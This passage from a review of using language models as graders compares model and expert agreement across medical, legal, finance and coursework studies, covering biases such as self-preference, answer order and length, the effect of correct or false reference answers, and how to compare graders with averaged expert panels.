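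The simplest method is to have the grader write a number or verdict in a fixed format. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model gives to the possible verdicts. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, A wins with 60% of their combined probability. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, used probabilities this way to choose the better of two answers.

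Graders can also give one answer an absolute score or check it against criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Their grader gets the case, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. An unreadable reply from the grader counts as "false".

If the criteria carry points, a common formula for an answer's score is

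score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

A rubric for the blood pressure question might give 9 points for "either ACE or ARBs, but not both" and 3 for advising a blood test, and deduct 9 for recommending both drugs. The answer that rules out the combination and advises a test would score 12/12, or 1. The reply "ACE or ARBs, or both" would score −9/12, or −0.75.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on professional tasks that produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. Its grader, GPT-6 Luna, can view the pages as images and run code to inspect spreadsheet formulas. The grader doesn't get the files that the tested model worked from, because each criterion already states the correct value.

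A grader's measured agreement with experts can depend on the rating scale. *RECITE* (2026) compared GPT-4o with ten experts on revised eligibility criteria and found a weighted kappa of 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, but a kappa of only 0.292 for yes-or-no verdicts. Part of the gap comes from weighted kappa counting near misses as partial agreement. The yes-or-no figure is also very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.286.

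### Which piece of work is better?

OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval*, which runs on GPT-5, compares a model's work with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's is better. If *H* is an expert's verdict and *A* is the grader's, their agreement is the average of

1 − |*H* − *A*|.

When one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, it counts as half agreement. The model grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

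The five-point gap is proportionally larger after accounting for chance agreement. Two raters who assigned wins, ties and losses at random, in the same proportions as each other, would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure. Experts' agreement was 20.8 points above that baseline and the grader's was 15.7 points above it, so the grader had at most about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

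As with the research reports, if experts disagree because of mistakes, their agreement with each other isn't an upper limit on a grader's agreement with them. On that assumption, and ignoring ties, each expert would pick the better piece of work about 82% of the time and OpenAI's grader about 74%.

The grader matched experts less well on work by strong OpenAI models. Some drop is normal, because experts also agree with each other less about strong models' work. But the grader came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, which suggests that it favoured its own developer's models. Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 tasks out of automatic grading because some needed internet access or programming languages that the grader couldn't run, and others depended on particular fonts or on sounds other than speech.

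Szymanski and colleagues found larger gaps with GPT-4, now several generations old. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared two models' answers to 25 questions from their field:

| Agreement on the better answer (%) | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68 | 64 |
| Experts with one another | 75 | 72 |

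A gain of four points is only one question out of 25, so telling GPT-4 to act as an expert may have made no real difference. The explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted answers short enough not to overwhelm a client. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 didn't flag. One psychologist, for example, criticised an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

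### One criterion at a time

Graders do better with criteria that leave little room for taste. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had professionals write 19,356 true-or-false criteria for 1,100 questions in law and finance. They told the professionals to cover one point per criterion and include everything needed to judge it. Two experts then marked answers to 101 of the questions, as did several model graders. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three graders with three attorneys on 341 criteria. Singh and colleagues had three experts mark work from 50 tasks. These are the kappas:

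| Material | Grader and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Law and finance questions (GPT-4.1) | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| Legal research (three graders) | 0.708 to 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Professional files (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.91 | 0.996 |

The second row measures agreement with the attorneys' majority verdict, both for the graders and for the individual attorneys.

GPT-4.1's lead in the first row is too small to matter. The experts were slightly ahead on F1, another measure of agreement, by 0.813 to 0.802. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, with a kappa of only 0.535.

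GPT-5.4 matched the majority of the attorneys on about 87% of criteria, while the attorneys themselves matched it on only 83.4%, even though each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority. If all three attorneys marked every criterion, they must have split two to one on about half of them. GPT-5.4 can therefore replace one attorney in this kind of marking, but this is partly because one attorney's decisions don't predict the other two's very reliably.

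The grader in the last row has the highest kappa but is the only one that falls clearly short of experts. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, while they agreed with one another on 99.8%. Singh and colleagues attribute the experts' near-perfect agreement to the criteria, which specify calculated values, tolerances and required fields. The experts could check these almost without error, so nearly all the disagreements were the grader's mistakes. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, sometimes because the right value appeared somewhere in the file although the model's final answer was different. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts passed, often because it required exact wording.

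Whether such mistakes matter depends on how researchers combine the verdicts. The average task has about 71 criteria. If a grader had an error rate of 3.8% and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 71 right only about 6% of the time. A score that requires every criterion to be met would therefore be unreliable, but averaging lets most mistakes cancel out. The grader's weighted scores for whole tasks correlated at 0.966 with the experts' scores. These figures may not apply to the full test, because the researchers checked only the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some easy passes.

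### Doctors' verdicts

Two medical studies report agreement as F1, which combines precision and recall as ROUGE's *F*-score does. The researchers calculate F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and average the two scores, so a grader can't score well just by giving the more common verdict.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and compared nine grader set-ups with doctors' verdicts on 997 criteria. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, scored highest, at 0.851 (kappa 0.70), and GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest, at 0.795. Two doctors compared with each other scored 0.756 (kappa 0.51).

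The graders' scores aren't directly comparable with the doctors', although all nine are higher. The researchers resolved the doctors' disagreements before testing the graders, so the graders were marked against the resolved verdicts, while each doctor was compared with another doctor's unreviewed verdicts. The two doctors agreed on 75.6% of criteria. If each made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would match a correct key about 86% of the time, roughly as often as the best grader. A fairer test would mark a sample of individual doctors against the final key, provided those doctors hadn't helped to write it.

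Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing graders with two separate groups of doctors, on 82,500 verdicts from each group:

| Compared with the doctors | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on doctors' verdicts | 0.826 |
| The other group of doctors | 0.772 |

Training a small model on doctors' verdicts helped more than using a much larger one. The researchers tested the trained grader on answers from 11 models whose answers it hadn't seen in training. However, all the models in the doctors' data had answered the same 250 cases, so the grader had probably learned how strictly doctors applied the criteria for those cases. It might do less well on new ones.

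### The same grader on different questions

The best evidence that the type of question matters comes from studies that use the same graders for several types. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three model graders on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They matched 96% to 98% of people's verdicts on whether something occurred in an answer. But when they rated quality, even the best grader, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the average human rating. The graders were consistent with one another, so adding more graders wouldn't have brought the scores much closer to people's.

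*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 collections of human judgements, together called JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one set about following instructions and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. People also found safety hard to agree on, with a kappa of only 0.27 between one person and the pooled verdict. But −0.24 is worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been using a different standard from the human raters.

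The models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, and more closely on text written by people than on text written by machines. These comparisons involve different collections, so agreement with experts could be lower because they happened to rate harder material. On *SummEval*, newer graders agreed more closely with the experts than with the crowd, so the pattern isn't universal.

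Newer models have narrowed the gap on some questions of overall quality. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and soundness. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. Qwen3.8-27B, which did best on the Japanese medical criteria, had a correlation of only 0.43 with the experts. A small model may be enough to check whether an answer contains a given point, while judging a research idea takes more knowledge.

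GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, which was also the hardest quality for everyone to agree on. All 72 ideas came from systems running on GPT-6 Astra. If the model is biased towards its own output, it may have scored every idea too high, and a correlation wouldn't show that.

### Right order, wrong level

A grader can rank answers well and still give every one the wrong score. If a teaching assistant gives three projects 70, 80 and 90, and a grader gives them 22, 32 and 42, the correlation is 1. But the grader's marks are all 48 points too low, and with a pass mark of 50 the grader would fail all three students.

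Alexander found differences of this size on 56 real student projects, which teaching assistants had already marked. The figures cover rubric items worth 100 points:

| Grader | Correlation with teaching assistants | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
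| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Opus ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did but marked them 41 points lower. Haiku's average mark was closest to the teaching assistants' average, but it ranked the projects least like they did. Its marks were typically 14 points off, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out in the average. GPT-6 Sol marked almost every project lower than the teaching assistant had. Its correlation of 0.61 is based on 56 projects, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75.

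The teaching assistants weren't necessarily right. They were marking students, some of whom had never written code before the course, and may have been generous. The model graders saw only the source files as text, and for these projects they had no record of whether the code ran.

Adding 48 points to each of GPT-6 Sol's marks would correct the average without changing the order, but the same correction might not work for other projects. GPT-6 Sol gave 92% to one project written by a model, and the correction would raise that to 140%. Correcting a grader's scores requires human marks for the same kind of work.

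Alexander also made seven copies of that model-written project and planted a different error in each. The original scored 95% on average across the seven graders, and a copy with the wrong main result still scored 92%. Only invented data lowered the score much, because the rubric gives such projects zero. Six graders gave that copy 0%, but Haiku gave it 100%. The rubric has 26 items, so it may be right for one mistake to lower the score by only a few points, but a reader would probably give a false main result more weight than that.

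A grader's strictness can also distort comparisons between models and experts. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, doctors judged that the models' answers met 51% to 54% of the criteria, and that answers written by other doctors met 34%. When GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers, the figure was only 36.9%. Comparing GPT-5.1's marks for the models with the doctors' marks for the doctors would therefore make the two look almost equal. Even the human marks allow only a rough comparison, because the doctors' answers covered a different sample of cases. Rankings of models changed less, and GPT-5.1 and the trained grader shared four of their top five.

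Graders that are stricter than human raters may sometimes be right. *EJAI* (2026) tested a system for discussing the local effects of data centres. Researchers and two model graders looked for unsupported claims. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the 185 claims, the researchers 9.5% on average and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 90.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.1%. But a grader that flagged nothing would have agreed with 90.5% of the researchers' labels, so raw agreement is no reason to prefer GPT-4o. Rechecking the claims that only GPT-6 Astra flagged would be more useful. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts cases where a grader had disagreed with them, the experts rarely stood by their original verdict.

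### Do models favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked the answers that all eight had given to medical questions. Every model favoured its own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

Some apparent self-preference is uncertainty. If a model gets a hard question wrong and can't tell whether its own answer or a correct one is right, it will pick its own about half the time. It would do just as badly with two unfamiliar answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four earlier studies and compared the results with judgements that didn't involve the grader's own answer. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half the results were no longer statistically significant.

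Uncertainty is unlikely to explain the medical result. A model that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in position 4.5 on average. Random ranking would therefore raise weak models and lower strong ones by about the same amount, so the average change across all eight would be close to zero, not 1.22. A model may instead include in its answers the same things it rewards as a grader, which would produce this result even if it never recognised its own work.

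Rubrics give model graders less opportunity to favour their own answers, but they don't eliminate the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when graders checked separate criteria, and on HealthBench it was larger for longer answers. In Alexander's study, which also used a rubric, models scored their own final projects about nine percentage points higher than other graders did.

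The usual precaution is to use a grader from another developer. Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI model to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. That is weak evidence, because it might have scored even lower with a neutral grader. Akyürek and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models led their ranking on the hardest questions. That lead may be deserved, but a second grader from another company would make the result more convincing.

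### Order and length

Researchers test for order bias by showing a grader the same two answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time. If the grader picks the same position both times, it has reversed its choice of answer. Random choice would produce a reversal 50% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders that had to pick a winner reversed their choice between 24% and 53% of the time. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, was no more consistent than random choice. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed its choice 78.7% of the time on one set of long texts, so its choices there depended mostly on position.

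Some graders strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders in 795 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed hardly any preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders and found less order bias in leading models and reasoning models than in small, cheap ones. It measured bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%, which was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a grader that sticks with the first position as often as the second also scores zero on this measure, however often its verdict changes when the order is swapped. Researchers should therefore report both this bias and how often the verdict changes.

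Randomising the order of the answers stops one model from benefiting overall, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. A better method is to run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, although this doubles the number of grader calls.

Length bias is harder to detect because human raters share it, so a grader that favours long answers will agree with them more. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that graders and people can seem to agree only because they share a bias. Comparing graders with experts who value brevity, such as the dietitians and psychologists, is more likely to reveal the problem. Graders also differ in how much length they tolerate. In the study of human rights cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave average conciseness scores of 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave 3.2 to 4.0.

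## Does a model grader do better with the expert answer in front of it?

A correct reference answer usually makes a model grader more accurate, especially on questions the grader can't answer itself. A wrong reference can make the grader less accurate than it would be with none. References help less with long answers, because one good answer doesn't show which others are acceptable.

### Marking without a key

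*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a grader without a reference can mark an answer only by solving the question itself. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, only one of them right, and the grader finds the right one with probability *c*. It passes an answer only if it matches its own solution. If the grader's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers and are unrelated to the mistakes in the answers it marks, then

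chance of passing a right answer = *c*, and chance of passing a wrong answer = (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

With four options, a grader that solves 70% of the questions passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A grader that solves only 25% passes 25% of each, so its marks are worthless. With free text, there are so many possible answers that wrong ones should rarely match by coincidence. But two models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistake, and the grader will then pass it. A correct reference avoids both problems, because the grader only has to compare two texts.

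### Finance questions with and without the answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference helps. Finance analysts wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, each taking about an hour to write and check. One question is how a two-year telephone lease costing $21,000 in total affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The answer includes an expense of $7,875.

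The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test for chatbots, and corrected its references. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses, 960 of them on finance. Three people labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict.

Five of the models then graded the responses as correct or incorrect. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human one. The table shows their kappas with the human labels, separately for questions that each grader had answered correctly and incorrectly itself:

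| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

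Without a reference, no grader had a kappa above 0.18 on the questions it had answered incorrectly. These questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but that can't explain why the human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses.

GPT-4o's F1 with the human reference was almost the same for both groups of questions (0.84 and 0.86). Kappa depends on the balance of verdicts, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on the questions it couldn't answer doesn't show that it graded those better.

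The comparison somewhat favours graders with the human reference, because the human labellers had the same reference and were told to treat it as correct. If a reference contained a mistake, a grader that repeated it would agree with the labels. This probably explains little of the gain, because the analysts had checked the references, but some mistakes remain. One published reference uses an appraised value of $550,744,249 where the question gives $550,750,000, though the final answer is 34.53% with either figure.

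### A weak grader with good references

Across all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with the human references. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. With the human references, GPT-4o reached 0.68, only slightly ahead of Qwen. So for questions like these, money may be better spent on good references than on a stronger grader.

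Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a person has to write the reference. For this they used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and combined the results of all five graders:

| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference, altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

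The margins of error are between 0.06 and 0.08, so the first two results may not really differ, and an unrelated reference had no clear effect. The altered references, which kept the style of the originals but led to a different final answer, hurt grading the most. Graders that used them marked many correct responses wrong.

The researchers conclude that it is enough for people to check a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch. This would save less work than it seems to, because GPT-4o got about 30% of the questions wrong. Experts would still have to write or repair the references for those questions, which are the ones where a model like GPT-4o most needs a reference. Graders also favoured their own responses more when they used their own answers as references.

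### Can a grader write its own reference?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions and then use their own answers as references to grade three weaker models. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step grading only for graders that got more than about half of the questions right themselves. The researchers expect the threshold to differ on other tests.

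The method fails when the grader is wrong, because its mistake becomes the standard. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or badly reasoned. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and got 0, when the area is 3. A grader that followed this reference would mark the correct answer wrong and accept 0.

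The finance study found a similar pattern. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct response from two, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though that drop is within the margin of error. The two groups can't be separated in advance, so the method is safest for graders that rarely get that kind of question wrong.

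Having each model write its own answer first does make it easier to choose a grader. Lin and colleagues found that without this step, there was only a weak link between whether a model could answer a question and whether it marked other answers to it correctly. In 25 of 33 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.3 after accounting for whether the marked answer was right. So graders don't simply solve each question and compare, as *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes. One reason is that they tend to pass too many answers. Mistral Large 2 passed 22 percentage points more of the MMLU Pro answers than were right. When graders used their own answers as references, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, so a model's test scores became a better guide to how well it would grade.

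### What happens when the reference is false?

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones to see whether graders would still mark by them. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference is "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". A grader that follows its instructions should pass "Bing Russell" and fail "Shere Khan".

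For each question, the researchers wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. The grader marked both answers against each reference. Its accuracy with one kind of reference is

*A* = ½ (share of matching answers passed + share of other answers failed),

and the accuracy gap is

*G* = *A*(original references) − *A*(false references).

A gap of zero means that the grader marks equally well by either reference. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. These are some of the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person or number:

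| Grader | Original references (%) | False references (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 |

When given false references, GPT-4o passed only 14.5% of the true answers and 14% of the answers that matched the false reference. It seems to have required an answer to both match the reference and be true, which hardly any answer can do when the reference is false. If it had just ignored the false references, it would have passed nearly all the true answers.

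Lee and colleagues stress that larger models have the problem too. This is true of the models that don't reason before they answer, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had a slightly larger gap than the 4-billion one. But the problem is small in the strongest reasoning models. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, and the larger Qwen reasoning model's gap was below 8 points on every set except SciQ. Only three of the 13 graders were reasoning models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. The results for GPT-4o may be a poor guide to the graders researchers use now.

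Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning increased its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and then marked the answer that matched it as wrong. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points.

The random references were often absurd, so a grader might reasonably treat them as errors in the data. Plausible false references are closer to mistakes a real answer key might contain. With these, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. This drop almost disappeared when the false reference was a mistake the grader had made itself. The graders could therefore do the task, but failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned.

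### When should a grader overrule the reference?

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure. That is the right standard when the reference contains information the grader lacks. For example, South Korea reorganised its fire-safety codes in 2022, and models such as GPT-4o often give the old rules. A grader that relied on its training instead of an up-to-date official answer would pass advice that is no longer valid.

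But the reference itself may be out of date. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives the example of a question about when two American football teams last played each other. The reference answer was 24 November 2024, and a grader wrongly passed a date almost two years earlier. The reference was correct only until the teams' next game. After that, a grader that followed it would fail every up-to-date answer.

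Whether overruling helps overall depends on how often the references are wrong. Let *e* be the share of wrong references, *v* the chance that the grader spots a wrong one, and *u* the chance that it rejects a correct one by mistake. Overruling corrects more references than it spoils only if

*ev* > (1 − *e*)*u*.

If 5% of references are wrong and the grader rejects half of those, it does more good than harm only if it rejects fewer than 2.6% of the correct ones. If 37.5% are wrong, as in the part of MT-Bench that Krumdick and colleagues checked, and it still rejects half of those, it can reject up to 30% of the correct ones. It therefore makes sense to tell a grader to follow references that experts have checked carefully, and to let it reject those that a model wrote if they seem wrong.

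Graders may follow a reference most readily when they can't detect that it is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders given deliberately false solutions to physics problems often marked correct student answers close to zero. They still ranked the answers fairly sensibly, and Gemini's rank correlation with human marks was 0.845 with no solution and 0.744 with a false one. On SciQ, by contrast, GPT-4o often failed answers that matched a false reference, probably because a wrong name is easier to detect than a mistake in a physics solution. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their gaps were smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are likely to have learned less well.

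Some references are correct but too narrow. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 of a grader's verdicts and found only one mistake. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference covered only one reading, who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model answered that the boy and girl have no names, and the grader accepted this although it didn't match the reference. The researchers counted the verdict as an error but found it hard to fault the answer.

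Incomplete reference answers mostly lead graders to fail good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based grading with human judgement on 624 answers. The grader wrongly passed 5 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Researchers can therefore usually trust a pass and spend their time rechecking the answers the grader failed.

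The grader could also give two verdicts, one on whether the answer matches the reference and one on whether the reference looks wrong. Krumdick and colleagues similarly told their human labellers to mark by the reference even if they thought it was wrong, but let them report the problem in a note. An expert can then correct the reference once, and every model gets marked against the same version.

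### Official answers help people too

People can sometimes mark answers in a field they don't know if they have a good reference. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. One question is whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide whether a floor is "windowless". The answer depends on a definition in a separate building decree.

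Two of the researchers, who had no special legal training, independently marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. They had the official reply and the relevant legal texts, and their marks agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The study didn't test marking without these materials, so it doesn't measure how much they helped, but two non-specialists seem unlikely to have agreed so well on Korean fire law without them.

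GPT-4o also graded the answers, with the official reply but without the legal texts:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human graders on 88.3% of answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. It was stricter, passing 62.1% of the answers while the humans passed 72.0%. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that only the humans accepted. Chae and colleagues explain that the model sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the official reply but less specific. Its instructions required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive", so part of the difference may come from how the model and the humans interpreted that requirement. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so self-preference should have made it more lenient.

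Badshah and Sajjad found that graders were similarly strict on short factual questions. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral often marked correct answers wrong when they differed from the reference in wording or level of detail. Mistral 7B sometimes did the opposite and disregarded a correct reference. Still, on three of the four main sets of questions, the five graders agreed with the majority of three human raters, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.97. So even these older models could usually mark short answers well when they had a reference.

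### Long answers with many good versions

For most of the questions so far, the reference states the one right conclusion. A summary or an essay can be good without resembling the reference at all. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared the two situations. On HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer, graders had to tell correct answers from false ones. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct and on false answers, so guessing gives 0.5:

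| What the grader received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither background information nor a reference | 0.645 |
| Background information | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, since the correct answers repeat the reference and the grader only has to notice the match.

On FRANK, a collection of summaries, the reference didn't help. A grader given a human-written reference summary instead of the article scored 0.552, while a grader given neither scored 0.565. Suppose an article reports that a bridge opened in May and cost £2 million, and the reference mentions only the opening. The grader then needs the article to check a summary that gives the cost. A grader given both the article and the reference seemed to rely mainly on the reference. FRANK's articles come from CNN/DM and XSUM, whose references are often poor, so better references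 might have helped more.

References can still be useful for open-ended tasks if the prompt explains how to use them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 graders on five sets of answers. Their average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and no reference, and 74.0% with a version that included one. Two new prompts with more guidance on using the reference raised average accuracy to at least 77.7%. With the better of the two, the graders also agreed with one another more often, on 81.4% of verdicts instead of 76.6%.

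*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, uses long model solutions in this more flexible way. The graders compare each essay with the solution section by section and mark the essay's results, reasoning and citations. They may give credit for a different argument only if it is legally sound. This is fairer to good essays that argue differently, but it brings back the original problem, because the grader must know enough law to judge an argument that isn't in the solution.

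The researchers also have the graders mark three control texts for each case: the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The model solution should get close to full marks and the other two very few. If the solution to a different case scores well, the grader is probably rewarding legal style, and if the repeated facts score well, it is giving credit for words that any essay on the case would contain. Another control would be a sound essay by a second expert who reached the result by a different argument. If the grader marked that essay far below the model solution, it would be treating the model solution as the only good answer.

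## How should human and model ratings be compared and combined?

A model grader makes mistakes even with a good reference answer, so researchers check its ratings against experts' ratings. This check can make the grader look better than it is when the experts' ratings are averaged, because averaging removes much of the individual variation that makes experts disagree with one another.

### When a grader seems to beat the experts

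In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an automated system. To test this grader, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI, and had ten pairs of reports judged by five experts per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

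Matching the majority that often is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that one report in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, as they did here. A majority of five picks the better report 83.7% of the time, because some of the individual mistakes cancel out. A sixth expert, no better than the others, would match that majority on

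0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163 = 63% of pairs.

The sixth expert agrees with the majority more often than with any one colleague, but is not a better judge than those colleagues. A grader at the same level would match at least eight out of ten majority verdicts nearly a quarter of the time.

Averaging can't explain the 68%, because that figure measures agreement with individual experts. On the same assumptions, even a perfect grader would match individual experts only 70% of the time, so 68% would be an excellent result. But with ten pairs of reports, the confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may be no better than a typical expert.

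### The highest correlation a grader can reach

The same effect occurs with scores. Suppose that each expert's score is the sum of a value that all the experts share and some independent noise. Single-rater reliability, *R*₁, is the share of the variance that comes from the shared value, and it equals the correlation between two experts. Averaging *k* experts leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the noise by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

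*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁),

which is called the Spearman-Brown formula. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5 and three raters, it gives 1.5/2 = 0.75.

A perfect grader would report the shared value *T* exactly. Its covariance with the panel's average *Y* is just the variance of *T*, because the noise is unrelated to *T*. The correlation is then

Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) Var(*Y*)) = √(Var(*T*)/Var(*Y*)) = √*R*ₖ,

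or about 0.87 for this panel. An ordinary expert from outside the panel would reach √(*R*₁*R*ₖ). These are the figures for panels of different sizes when *R*₁ is 0.5:

| Raters in the panel | Panel reliability | Perfect grader | One more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
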